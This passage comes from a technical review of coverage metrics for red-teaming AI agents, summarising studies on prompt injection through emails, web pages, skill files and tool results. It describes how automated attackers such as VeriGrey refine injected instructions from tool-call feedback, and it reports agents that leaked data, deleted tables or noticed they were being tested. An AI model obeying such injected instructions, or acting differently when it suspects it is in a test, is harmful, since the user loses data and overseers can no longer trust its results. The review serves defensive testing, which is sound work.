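|---|---|---|
| C2, allowed tools | Allowed calls that the agent made | 45 of 65 (69%) |
| C3, restricted tools | Forbidden calls that the agent attempted | 23 of 248 (9%) |
| C4, delegations | Handovers that took place | 31 of 41 (76%) |

The abstract instead gives 54 of 75 allowed tools and 36 of 48 delegations. The table's totals are more likely to be right, because they match the results for the individual systems and, with the 49 agents included, add up to the 403 obligations given in the abstract. The paper gives no test results for C1.

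In the four simplest systems, where each allowed tool was at most one handover from the starting agent, the tests covered all seven allowed edges. Many of the failures came from one investment system, where the tests covered only 13 of 24 allowed tools. Many of the tools missed there were handovers that the extraction software had wrongly listed as tools, and the test software couldn't call them. A low score can thus come from errors in the list as well as gaps in the testing. Without that system, coverage of allowed tools is 32 of 41 (78%).

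These results show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence of how current agents behave. The experimenters ran each evaluation once, mostly on demonstration or research projects, and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, both to write the requests and to run the agents. The tools were stand-ins that recorded calls without carrying them out. In a separate test, the stand-ins returned malformed data and the agent sometimes made up a plausible answer. The agent still passed, because the test checked only that it attempted the call, kept running and gave a substantial reply without exposing the raw error.

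### What happened at the other 225 restrictions

Under the paper's definition of C3, a refusal or a block should count as evidence that a restriction came into play. The experiment counted only attempted forbidden calls, so its result for restricted tools, 23 of 248, measures what this report earlier called failure coverage rather than C3. For the other 225 restrictions, the agent may have received a tempting request and declined to make the call, or never received one. The totals don't distinguish between these cases, so reached coverage could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

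In the customer-service system, a test can fail to reach the agent it targets. Testing whether the questions agent will change a seat requires a seat-change request, but such requests tend to go, correctly, to the seat-booking agent. The system recorded no violations of its four restrictions, but if the questions agent never saw the request, it had no opportunity to misuse the seat-change tool. An attacker might still reach that agent another way, such as by hiding instructions in an answer it looks up.

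The count of zero also leaves out a forbidden call. During a test of the seat-booking agent, the triage agent tried to look up an answer, which is one of the four things the system forbids. Kahani and Bagherzadeh rightly cite this as evidence that their logging worked, but they didn't count it as a violation because the test was aimed at a different agent. Counting forbidden calls wherever they occur would change the result from zero to one of four. The total of 23 may be too low for the same reason.

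Developers may not have deliberately forbidden all these calls either. In the paper, a pair of agent and tool can be allowed, forbidden or unspecified, and unspecified pairs create no obligations. Yet in all ten systems, the allowed and forbidden pairs add up to exactly the number of agents times the number of tools, which leaves no pairs unspecified. The extraction software therefore seems to have treated everything that wasn't allowed as forbidden. In the original systems, an agent might have had no way to call a tool that its developers hadn't given it. The experiment supplied stand-ins that recorded the attempt and returned a refusal, so an attempted call shows that the model chose badly but not necessarily that the deployed system was vulnerable.

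Treating every gap as a restriction also gives large systems a lot of weight. A venture-capital system with 12 agents and 12 tools accounts for 132 of the 248 restrictions but only 6 of the 23 violations. Without it, the violation rate rises from 9% to 15%. If all ten systems count equally, the average rate is 16%.

A more useful report would separate the restrictions that an agent violated, those it encountered and respected, and those for which there is no evidence. Suppose the testers of the divided office assistant write a test for each of its eight restrictions. The log contains an attempted forbidden call for one restriction, refusals for three and nothing relevant for the other four. Attempted coverage is 100%, reached coverage, which matches the definition of C3, is 50%, and failure coverage is 12.5%.

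### Testing the harness that handles the calls

If the model attempts a forbidden call, the harness may still block it. Whether it does depends on ordinary code, which developers can test with established methods. They have no such methods for the agent as a whole. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, and says that teams rely on their own judgement for each project.

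*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents. The researchers traced the model's output through each program to find the harness code that depends on it, such as the code that interprets a reply or checks a proposed tool call. On average, this code made up 22% of a program's lines but 32% of its branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision.

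The developers' tests ran an average of 44% of these lines and 41% of these branches. Line coverage was 5% for RD-Agent, which automates research and development, but 93% for the coding agent Kimi Code. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable tools for simulating model replies and tool results, which probably made it easier to test many situations.

A test can run a line of code without checking that it works correctly. Mutation testing checks for this by planting known faults in a program and measuring what share of them the tests detect. Here, the tests detected 34% on average, ranging from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code. About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the fault, so the tests missed more than 40% of the faults they reached.

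The researchers also sampled 700 decision points in this code to see whether tests had tried every outcome. For example, full coverage of a check on whether a payment exceeds the user's limit would require testing one payment above the limit and one below it.

| Type of decision | Sampled | Every outcome tested |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tool calls | 165 | 63 (38%) |
| Applying policies | 30 | 15 (50%) |
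| Coordinating the agent's work | 98 | 14 (14%) |
| All decisions | 700 | 179 (26%) |

The first two rows sort the same 700 decisions in different ways, so some decisions may appear in both. Policy checks had the highest share covered, but the sample included only 30 of them, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. They may also be easier to cover because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that just returns yes or no. Such a test shows that the harness follows the result it receives, but it doesn't check whether the real policy returns the right one.

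Few developers test these controls systematically against attacks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that most tests in agent projects are conventional regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Tests for boundary violations, hostile content and tool use over several steps were much less systematic. Red-teamers with access to the source code could find some of the gaps by recording which branches run during their attacks. For example, they might find that the branch that rejects a payment never ran in the office assistant's 40 trajectories.

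Branch coverage can still miss a dangerous argument. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, replaces passwords and other secrets with labels before it saves its history. Xiong and colleagues found that it did this for text in a list but not for text in a nested list, so secrets there stayed in the saved file. A test with an ordinary list containing a number could have run the same branch without revealing the problem. The developers confirmed the fault and fixed it.

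The researchers found it with HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this kind of code. They also tried HarnessTester on 250 known faults that the projects' existing tests couldn't detect, giving it each fault's location but not a description of what was wrong. It detected 43, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose test generators. In a separate comparison of code coverage, its average gains were less than twice those of the strongest alternatives, so greater coverage alone probably doesn't explain the difference in faults detected. HarnessTester also looks up what each part of the harness requires from the others, so that its simulated replies and tool calls are valid. Without this step, it detected only 15 of the 250 faults.

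## Which sequences of actions were tested, and how many remain unseen

Some failures depend on the order in which an agent calls its tools. If the office assistant reads a hostile email and then shares a private file, the email may have caused the leak, but it can't have if the assistant shared the file first. Both runs call the same two tools, so tool coverage doesn't distinguish them.

A sequence can also do harm even when each step looks reasonable. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to resolve a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. Following a 12-step plan, the agent gathered the customer's contact details, payment records and internal support notes. It then posted them to a chat channel shared with an outside collections company. The agent needed most of those lookups for the task, but posting the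 combined results in that channel caused the harm.

### Pairs of calls

Ordered-pair coverage is the simplest measure of which action sequences were tested. Testers count the different pairs of consecutive tool calls in the logs and divide by the number of possible pairs. The office assistant's eight tools make 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs, including each tool followed by itself. If its 40 trajectories contain 16 of these pairs, coverage is 25% (all figures for the assistant are invented).

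This percentage doesn't show whether the testers covered the dangerous pairs. The assistant never called its file-sharing tool in these trajectories, so the 16 pairs include at most six of the eight that lead from a mail-reading tool to an acting tool.

Testers also have to decide whether the two calls in a pair must be adjacent. If the assistant reads a hostile email, checks the calendar and then pays an invoice, a count of adjacent pairs misses the link between the email and the payment. A count that allows other calls in between includes it. A trajectory of five calls then contributes up to ten pairs instead of four, so coverage rises faster for the same amount of testing.

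Many pairs of tools make no practical sense, especially when an agent has hundreds of tools. The 914 tools in *X-AgentRed* make 835,396 ordered pairs. A language model judged which tools produce something another tool needs, such as a document for a sharing tool to send, which left 29,367 pairs, or 3.5%. The shorter list is easier to cover, but it could omit pairs that matter for prompt injection. For example, a hostile email can cause an agent to delete a file even if the deletion tool needs nothing from the email.

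### Whole paths

*AgentAssay* also measures complete sequences, which it calls decision paths. Each step in a path records whether the agent reasoned, replied or called a tool, and which tool it called. Two trajectories have the same path only if every step matches. Path coverage is the number of distinct paths observed divided by an estimate of the number of feasible paths.

The number of distinct sequences depends on how much detail the testers record. Jung and colleagues merge consecutive calls to the same tool, so reading three emails and then paying an invoice gives the same path as reading five and then paying. Merging removes trivial differences, but it would also hide a case where the assistant pays an invoice twice in a row. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records each call's arguments as well as the tool's name. This distinguishes a payment to a known supplier from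 one to a stranger, but it also treats opening two different harmless emails as different actions.

The same 40 office trajectories could give these invented counts, which consider only tool calls:

| What the path records | Distinct paths | Seen once | Seen twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names in order | 22 | 15 | 4 |
| Tool names, with repeats merged | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| Tool names and all arguments | 40 | 40 | 0 |

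If testers record all the tool-call arguments, every trajectory looks new, even if they have tried much the same attack 40 times. A better compromise might be to record only the details that affect the risk, such as whether a payee is already on file.

### Estimating how many paths remain

If an agent's developers have drawn up an explicit graph of the steps it can take, *AgentAssay* can list every path up to a chosen length. For other agents, it uses the Chao1 estimator. If testers have seen *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ appeared once and *f*₂ appeared twice, then:

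estimated total = d + f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

For the first row of the office example, this gives 22 + 15² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50.1 paths. Path coverage is therefore 22 ÷ 50.1, or about 44%.

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many species a survey missed. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, trace it to a 1984 paper by Chao. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treats each input as an animal and each path through the program as a species, and multiplies the added term by (n − 1) ÷ n, where *n* is the number of tests. For the office assistant, this lowers the estimated total slightly, to 49.4.

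The same log gives a Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trajectory will follow a new path. The estimate is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of trajectories, here 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. Good (1953) published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, credited Alan Turing with its central formula, and suggested applying it to vocabulary and chess openings as well as animals.

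Chao1 estimates that the testers haven't seen about 28 of the 50 paths, or 56%. Good–Turing estimates that these missing paths account for about 37.5% of trajectories, a smaller share because they tend to be rare. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for judging how often an agent will do something untested, while Chao1 gives a better idea of how much a search for rare failures still has to find. Neither accounts for how harmful the missing paths are.

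The two figures can be much further apart. After 12 hours of fuzzing an image-processing library, Böhme estimated that his tool had found 77.6% of the paths it could reach, but the chance that the next input would reveal a new one was only about seven in a million.

Good–Turing can also give an upper limit on the estimated risk of failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error, the chance that the next one will do so is at most the chance of discovering something new. This assumes that the testers would recognise an error if it occurred. If all 40 office trajectories had been safe, this limit would be 37.5%, which is too high to be much use. A direct calculation gives a tighter limit of about 7%, because if more trajectories than that were unsafe, a random sample of 40 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no failures.

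### Why Chao1 gives a lower bound

Chao and Colwell derive the bound for a closely related estimator, Chao2, and the same reasoning works here. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen paths' total probability is *f*₁ ÷ *n*, or 37.5%. Dividing this total by the average probability of an unseen path would give the number of unseen paths, but nobody knows that average.

Good's formula does give an average for the paths seen once:

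2f₂ ÷ (n × f₁) = 8 ÷ 600 = 1.33%

Unseen paths should be no more common, on average, than paths seen once. There should therefore be at least 37.5 ÷ 1.33, or about 28, of them. Written in symbols, the division is:

(f₁ ÷ n) ÷ (2f₂ ÷ (n × f₁)) = f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

Chao1 adds this term to the observed count. The term is close to the true number of unseen paths if those paths are about as common as the ones seen once. If they are on average half as common, there are about 56 of them, so the true total is 78 and path coverage is 28% instead of 44%. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that an open-ended agent may have infinitely many paths, but Chao1 still gives a finite total.

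A small sample adds further uncertainty. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 29 to 123 paths for the office log, so path coverage could be anywhere from 18% to 75%, even before allowing for unusually rare paths.

The level of detail used to compare paths matters at least as much. Merging repeated calls lowers the estimated total from 50 to 27 paths and raises coverage from 44% to 63%. Including all the arguments leaves no paths seen twice, so the usual formula would divide by zero. Chao and Colwell's substitute for such cases gives a total of about 800 paths and coverage of 5%. A team should therefore publish its rule for comparing paths, along with the number of paths seen once and twice.

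### How one more trajectory changes the result

Path coverage can fall as testing continues, because the estimated total changes along with the number of paths found. The effect of the office assistant's 41st trajectory depends on which path it follows:

| Path of the 41st trajectory | Distinct paths | Estimated total | Path coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 23 | 55.0 | 42% |
| Previously seen once | 22 | 41.6 | 53% |
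| Previously seen twice | 22 | 59.5 | 37% |
| Previously seen more often | 22 | 50.1 | 44% |

Finding a new path lowers coverage here because it raises the estimate of how many remain unseen. *AgentAssay* describes this case, but the third row shows that coverage can fall even further when a run finds no new path. When a path seen twice appears again, *f*₂ drops from four to three, which raises the estimated total. A change of several percentage points after one run is therefore weak evidence of whether testing has improved.

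The same formulas can help a team plan further testing. Böhme uses one to predict how many more items additional tests will find. If the office testers ran another 40 trajectories from the same source, they could expect about 12 new paths, for a total of about 34. Böhme notes that ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size, or 80 trajectories here.

### Counting states instead of paths

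Different paths can leave an agent in much the same position. *AgentAssay* also proposes state coverage, where a state combines the agent's place in its workflow, its stored information and its recent conversation. Since natural language makes the number of exact states effectively infinite, testers group similar states together. If they observe *s* groups, state coverage is:

state coverage = 1 − e^(−s ÷ λ)

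The constant λ is the number of groups the testers expect for that kind of agent. Each new group raises coverage by less than the one before, and coverage never reaches 100%.

For the office assistant, testers might record whether it has read outside content, whether it has private data in its context, and whether the user has approved its next action. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight states. If the testers observe all eight and set λ to 8, the formula gives only 63%. Setting λ to 4 raises this to 86% without any more testing. Reporting the fraction observed, eight of eight, is clearer when there are so few states. The exponential formula makes more sense when nobody can list all the states, but the result then depends heavily on an estimate of how many to expect.

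### When testers choose the trajectories

Chao1 and Good–Turing both assume random sampling. Chao and Colwell require the sampling units to be random and independent, and Böhme adds that the probability of each path mustn't change much during testing. Red-teamers often break these assumptions deliberately, because they look for unusual behaviour and follow up attacks that seem promising.

Testers' choices can raise or lower the estimates of how much remains unseen. If testers design each test to differ from the last, they will see more paths only once, and both the Chao1 and Good–Turing estimates will be higher. If they run 20 tests twice and the agent takes the same path in both runs of each test, no path will appear only once. Estimated coverage will then be 100% under Chao1, and the estimated chance of finding a new path will be zero under Good–Turing, however narrow the 20 tests were.

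The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* describes a similar problem with animals that move in herds or flocks. Reworded attacks are like a herd, since testers who find one are likely to find others like it. One partial solution is Chao2, which counts the sampling units that contain a species instead of the individuals. Suppose the 40 office trajectories came from ten attack ideas, each run four times. The testers could treat each idea as one unit, so a path that appeared four times for the same idea would count only once. The ten ideas might still be a poor sample of possible attacks.

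The estimates also cover only what the testing method can produce. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If the office testers never put hostile instructions in calendar invitations, neither estimate accounts for the paths that such invitations could trigger. The 37.5% is the chance that the testers' next trajectory will be one they haven't seen before. To estimate that chance for the next real user, the team would need a sample of real use. *AgentAssay* can calculate coverage from recorded production runs, but ordinary records may contain few attacks.

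Böhme's experiments provide some evidence that the methods can tolerate imperfect sampling. He tested six programs for a total of 8.2 months with a fuzzer that changes its inputs in response to what it finds. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, but some predictions were far off. From the first ten minutes of testing the image library, he predicted that the share of statements covered would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% over the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. He attributes this to the fuzzer's changing choice of inputs.

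His path estimates for that library also show that Chao1 can overestimate in practice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, so the estimated total was about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. Chao1 gives a lower bound on average under random sampling, but the fuzzer's behaviour changed as it ran, which probably contributed to the overestimate.

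Agent testers usually have far less data. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is below 1 ÷ *n*. With 40 random trajectories, the 37.5% estimate could therefore have a typical error of up to 16 percentage points, and choosing the trajectories rather than sampling them at random could add more. Researchers are still examining how well these methods work even for fuzzing. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to assess the methods' estimates of how much of a program is reachable.

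### Using new sequences to guide an attack

Testers can use new sequences to decide what to try next without estimating how many sequences exist. Zhang, Kang, Böhme and colleagues built VeriGrey on this idea. Ordinary fuzzers keep an input if it makes the program run a new branch of code. The researchers argue that this rule works poorly for agents, because an agent can run the same surrounding code while using different tools for very different purposes.

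VeriGrey starts by planting a hostile instruction in a tool result and running the agent. If the attack fails but produces a new sequence of tool calls, VeriGrey keeps the instruction and uses a language model to improve it. It gives the instruction one extra rewrite for each of three discoveries: a new tool, a new transition between tools, or a new complete sequence. The language model also receives the agent's tool calls, which can show whether the agent ignored the instruction or tried to follow it and got stuck.

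The researchers tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. They ran a separate campaign for each of 97 user tasks, with up to 100 agent runs per campaign and an average of 8.7 harmful actions to induce. Their measure was the share of those actions that the agent completed at least once, which is a form of failure coverage. They also tested VeriGrey with each of its two main features removed:

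| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| Without feedback from tool calls | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| Without linking the attack to the user's task | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |

Feedback raised the overall result by 11.1 percentage points and doubled success on the hard actions. The researchers suggest it helps most there because those actions usually need more steps. Linking the attack to the user's task had a larger overall effect. For example, VeriGrey might tell a coding agent that it must read a secret file before it can fix a bug.

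The experiment doesn't isolate the value of new sequences, because turning off the feedback also removed the record of tool calls from the rewriting step. Without feedback, VeriGrey kept every instruction and rewrote each one once. The record may have helped even if favoring new sequences didn't. An experiment that kept the record but selected instructions at random would separate these effects. VeriGrey also includes arguments when it compares sequences, so minor differences in arguments could make many runs look new.

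### Tools reached, budgets and overlap

Jung and colleagues explored long sequences with a different method. They started with their graph of 914 tools, chose one that could cause a particular harm, and worked backwards at random through tools that could lead to it. A language model then turned each sequence into a realistic scenario with a harmless user request. The researchers tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 250 scenarios each and compared the results with two earlier methods, STAC and TRACE.

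They plotted tool coverage after each path, counting every tool that the agent had called so far. A curve that levels off suggests that more tests of the same kind would reach few new tools. X-AgentRed's curve was still rising when testing ended. The final averages across the four models were:

| Method | Tools reached | Tool calls per path | Paths with confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | 41.5% | 23.2 | 19.2% |
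| STAC | 13.9% | 7.8 | 10.5% |
| TRACE | 23.7% | 3.3 | 2.7% |

X-AgentRed's paths were longer than STAC's, so it had more chances to reach tools over the same number of paths. Over 250 paths, X-AgentRed made about 5,800 calls and reached about 379 tools, while STAC made about 1,950 calls and reached about 127. Both averaged about 65 tools per 1,000 calls. Jung and colleagues warn that TRACE's coverage includes tools reached during repeated searches for a working attack, while its figure for calls per path leaves those searches out.

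Much of X-AgentRed's threefold advantage in tool coverage could come from making three times as many calls. It may still be the more efficient method, since it matched the other method's average rate of finding new tools over a much longer run, and new tools usually become harder to find as testing continues. Plotting coverage against calls or cost would give a fairer comparison.

Counting whole paths helps little when sequences are this long. Even with repeated calls merged, 998 of X-AgentRed's 1,000 paths were distinct when counted separately for each model. At least 996 paths appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next path is new would be above 99%. That estimate would probably stay high for a long time, even if the agent's failures had become repetitive.

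Jung and colleagues also compared the tools used in successful attacks. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tools two attacks share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if one office attack uses search mail, read mail and pay invoice, and another uses read mail, pay invoice and send mail, they share two of four tools, so the overlap is 0.5. The median overlap for X-AgentRed's successful attacks was between 0 and 0.065, depending on the model. Overlap was low for all three methods, and X-AgentRed didn't consistently have the lowest.

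This measure ignores order, so reading an email and then sending a file has an overlap of 1 with sending the file and then reading the email. Attacks with low overlap may also exploit the same weakness. X-AgentRed creates some new attacks by replacing tools that aren't essential to the harm. In one case, it changed how the agent looked up a meeting note but kept the later steps of locating a company vehicle and unlocking it in a public garage. The change reduced the overlap between the original and new paths, but both led to the same harmful action.

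## How varied the websites, applications and environments were

The same sequence of tool calls can cause harm in one environment but not in another. If the office assistant reads a message and then shares a file, the outcome depends on who sent the message, what the file contains and whether the harness requires the user's approval first. Testers can cover many tools and sequences without varying any of these conditions.

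### What counts as an environment

An environment is everything outside the model that affects what an agent sees and what its actions do. It has several parts that testers can vary separately:

| Part of the environment | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Site | A browser agent visits a forum instead of a shop |
| Application | The office assistant works with a different mail program |
| Toolkit (a set of related tools) | Its calendar tools can also cancel events |
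| Stored data | Its mailbox holds 10,000 messages instead of ten |
| Harness | The user must approve each payment |
| Setting | Payments go through a real bank instead of a simulated one |

The format of a page can matter too. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same pages in several formats and asked them to detect prompt injections. GPT-OSS 20B wrongly flagged 30% of harmless pages when it read them as HTML and 15% as Markdown, a simpler text format.

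### Why the number of sites can mislead

Suppose a team runs 100 tests of a browser agent on five websites, with 80 tests on one site and five on each of the others. The team can truthfully report five sites, but most of its evidence comes from one. The effective number of sites accounts for this. If pᵢ is the share of tests on site i, then:

effective number of sites = 1 ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ²

In this example, the result is 1 ÷ (0.8² + 4 × 0.05²) = 1 ÷ 0.65, or 1.54. An even split would give 5. Ecologists call this measure the inverse Simpson index. Economists use the sum of squared shares, which they call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration.

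Even with 20 tests on each site, the 100 results aren't independent, because tests on the same site share its layout, content and weaknesses. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike results within a site are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different sites, and 1 if every test on a site gives the same result. Survey statisticians use it to calculate a design effect, where m is the number of tests per site:

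design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 100 tests carry about as much information as 100 ÷ 6.7, or 15, independent ones. Running more tests on the same five sites could not raise this above 5 ÷ 0.3, or about 17. Spreading the 100 tests over 20 sites would raise it to about 45.

The effective number of sites can also be used to calculate the design effect. For the uneven split, m is the number of tests divided by the effective number of sites, 100 ÷ 1.54 = 65. The design effect is 20.2, so the 100 tests are equivalent to about five independent tests. This reduction applies when a team wants to predict results on new sites. It doesn't apply if the agent will only visit the five tested sites, although the team would still need enough tests on each.

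A team has to estimate ρ from its own results. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data for a rough estimate across kinds of work. Chen, Liu and colleagues built more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, such as finance, travel and coding, and ran 1,998 tests in which a third party tried to redirect the agent. Attacks on Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 25.2% of tests on average, but in 0% in research, 4.5% in browsing and 56.0% in coding. The spread across all 14 domains implies that ρ is about 0.18. If the tests were divided evenly among the domains, they would give about as much information about new domains as 75 independent tests.

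### Where more sites changed the results

Many browser studies use only a few sites, and some reuse sites from earlier work. *WebTrap* (2026), for example, takes its web attack goals from an earlier benchmark that used the code-sharing site GitLab and the forum Reddit.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated attacker on four simulated web applications and reported results for each. The tests used an agent based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Attacks fully succeeded in 3 of 15 runs on a code-sharing site, 5 of 15 on a marketplace and 7 of 15 on a forum. Differences this large could easily arise by chance, and the attacker pursued mostly different goals on each site. Two sites shared one goal, deleting the user's account, which succeeded in one of five runs on each.

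The fourth application, a database manager, appeared only in attacks that started elsewhere. In two of five runs, a malicious reply to a marketplace listing led the agent to log in to the database manager and delete a table of orders. Testing each application separately would have missed this failure, so teams may also need to count the pairs of applications that an agent can use together.

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) built eight simulated sites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, with 24 multi-step tasks. None of 140 handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. This count excludes a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. Because the success rate was zero on every site, adding more of these sites did not change the overall rate.

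Assuming 140 independent tests, Saban calculates that the true success rate is probably below 2.6%. If the tests were spread evenly over the eight sites and ρ were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 24 independent tests, and the limit would rise to about 15%. Either limit applies only to handwritten attacks like these.

The same two models did much worse as coding agents. In these tests, the attacker hid instructions in a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. The most effective attack succeeded in all 40 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. The other two methods tried on Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in all 80 attempts. Saban concludes that training against browser attacks hasn't carried over to coding. However, the attacks and the scoring method differed between the two sets of tests, although Saban says only the environment did.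 The comparison shows that browser tests can't replace coding tests, but not how much of the gap comes from the environment.

The DTap results also vary by domain, and the weakest domain differs between agents, so a team can't assume that one agent's riskiest domain will be another's. Coding was Claude Code's worst domain, but attacks on GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw harness succeeded in only 7.9% of coding tests, compared with 42.4% in office workflows. In browser tests, attacks succeeded 62.2% of the time against Google's agent kit with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.5% of the time against Claude Code.

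Overall, these studies found much larger differences between kinds of work than between websites. But the evidence on websites is limited, because Saban's attacks never worked and Syros and colleagues ran few tests.

### Simulated and live settings

Red-teamers usually test agents in simulated environments because live tests can harm other people. *SafeSearch* (2025) notes that testing a search agent on a real search engine would mean manipulating its rankings, which most developers can't do safely. But simulations tend to be tidier than the real web. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its generated websites because earlier test sites left them out.

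*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) first tested five agent frameworks on 500 tasks built from five simplified page templates. The researchers then copied pages from 26 real websites and added four kinds of attack to each, making 104 test pages. The attack success rate was 12.4% lower on these realistic pages, where agents often failed because they clicked the wrong thing, went to the wrong site or crashed. Among runs that ended in a successful attack or a refusal, the attack success rate stayed above 70%.

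The researchers conclude that the agents were no more resistant to attack on the realistic pages. This is a good reason to expect the rate to rise as agents get better at using complicated pages, but the lower figure is still the better estimate of how often those agents would have done harm at the time. The smaller set of tests may also be more informative about new sites. If ρ is 0.3, the 104 pages are equivalent to about 55 independent tests, and the 500 template tasks to only about 16.

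Agents may also behave differently if they notice that a setting is simulated. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that ran life support for a simulated crew. In early experiments, the agents inferred that they were in a simulation from clues such as placeholder names and two readings with the same timestamp. After the researchers fixed these problems, words such as "simulation" appeared in three reports across 672 runs, and the agents did not claim in any of them that the setting was simulated. The agents may still have suspected it without writing it down.

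Attacks collected from real websites make tests more realistic, but they aren't necessarily a representative sample. Most of the 38,675 attacked pages in BrowseSafe++ contain injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on 12 types of website between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers found them with a detection model and a set of text patterns, so the collection leaves out any attack that both missed. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks for some agents when replayed unchanged, but the average success rate was 78.79% when an automated attacker rewrote them in response to each agent's behaviour. An agent's low failure rate on the collected attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how it would perform against an attacker who keeps trying.

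Live tests can be narrow as well. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) reports a test in which four commercial browser agents read a live review page and recommended a product. The page contained an attack that exploited the agents' response to safety warnings. Microsoft Edge and Brave chose the attacker's product in all 20 trials, Perplexity's Comet in 60% and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. These results are good evidence that the products differ, but every trial of this attack used the same page, so the effective number of sites is one.

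### The same model in a different harness

Changing only the harness can change the failure rate more than many changes of website. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, ran four models in three open-source harnesses on the same 128 cases, three times each. Each case combined an ordinary request with a malicious instruction in something the agent would read. The attack success rates were:

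| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two harnesses. Bai and colleagues suggest that harnesses give the model different information about where content came from and what the user has authorised. But in all three harnesses, attacks worked best on average when the agent was setting up its own connections, credentials and policies.

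The harness's effect on attack success can vary by domain. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in two harnesses, OpenAI's agent kit and OpenClaw. The average attack success rate was 46.7% in OpenAI's kit and 35.6% in OpenClaw. In office workflows the rates were 63.1% and 26.1%, but in the legal, medical and telecom domains they differed by little more than one percentage point. The researchers had developed the attacks against an agent built with OpenAI's kit, which may have made that harness look more vulnerable.

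Which harness does better can also depend on the attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude Opus model received identical files with malicious setup instructions in two harnesses. The model detected the attack in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, which pauses before carrying out commands, but in 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Copilot CLI did better on a variant of the attack.

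Other studies found smaller effects. The five frameworks in *When Bots Take the Bait* all used GPT-4o, and their attack success rates ranged from 62.6% to 72.0%. *Trojan Horse* (2026), which tested coding agents on poisoned code repositories, concludes that security depends mainly on the model. But average success rates can be similar even when the outcomes of individual cases differ. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a Qwen model ran the same 570 cases in two harnesses, and the overall success rates differed by less than three percentage points. Yet the model succeeded on 75 cases only in the first harness and on 59 only in the second, so the outcomes differed in 23.5% of cases.

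A team that changes its harness should therefore rerun its tests, even if the model stays the same. The attacker's harness can matter too. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) describes a study by the security company Lasso in which changing only the software around an automated attacker changed its strategy and whether network defences blocked it.

### Testing on agents and tools left out of training

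Another way to measure the value of variety is to train a system in some environments and test it in others. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, did this with an automated red-teamer. They trained a small model to attack 200 simulated agents, which used 304 tools from 26 toolkits. They then tested it on 16 agents with 123 tools from 12 toolkits, in four groups of four:

- agents that had appeared in training
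- new agents whose tools had all appeared in training
- new agents with some familiar tools and some new ones
- new agents with only new tools

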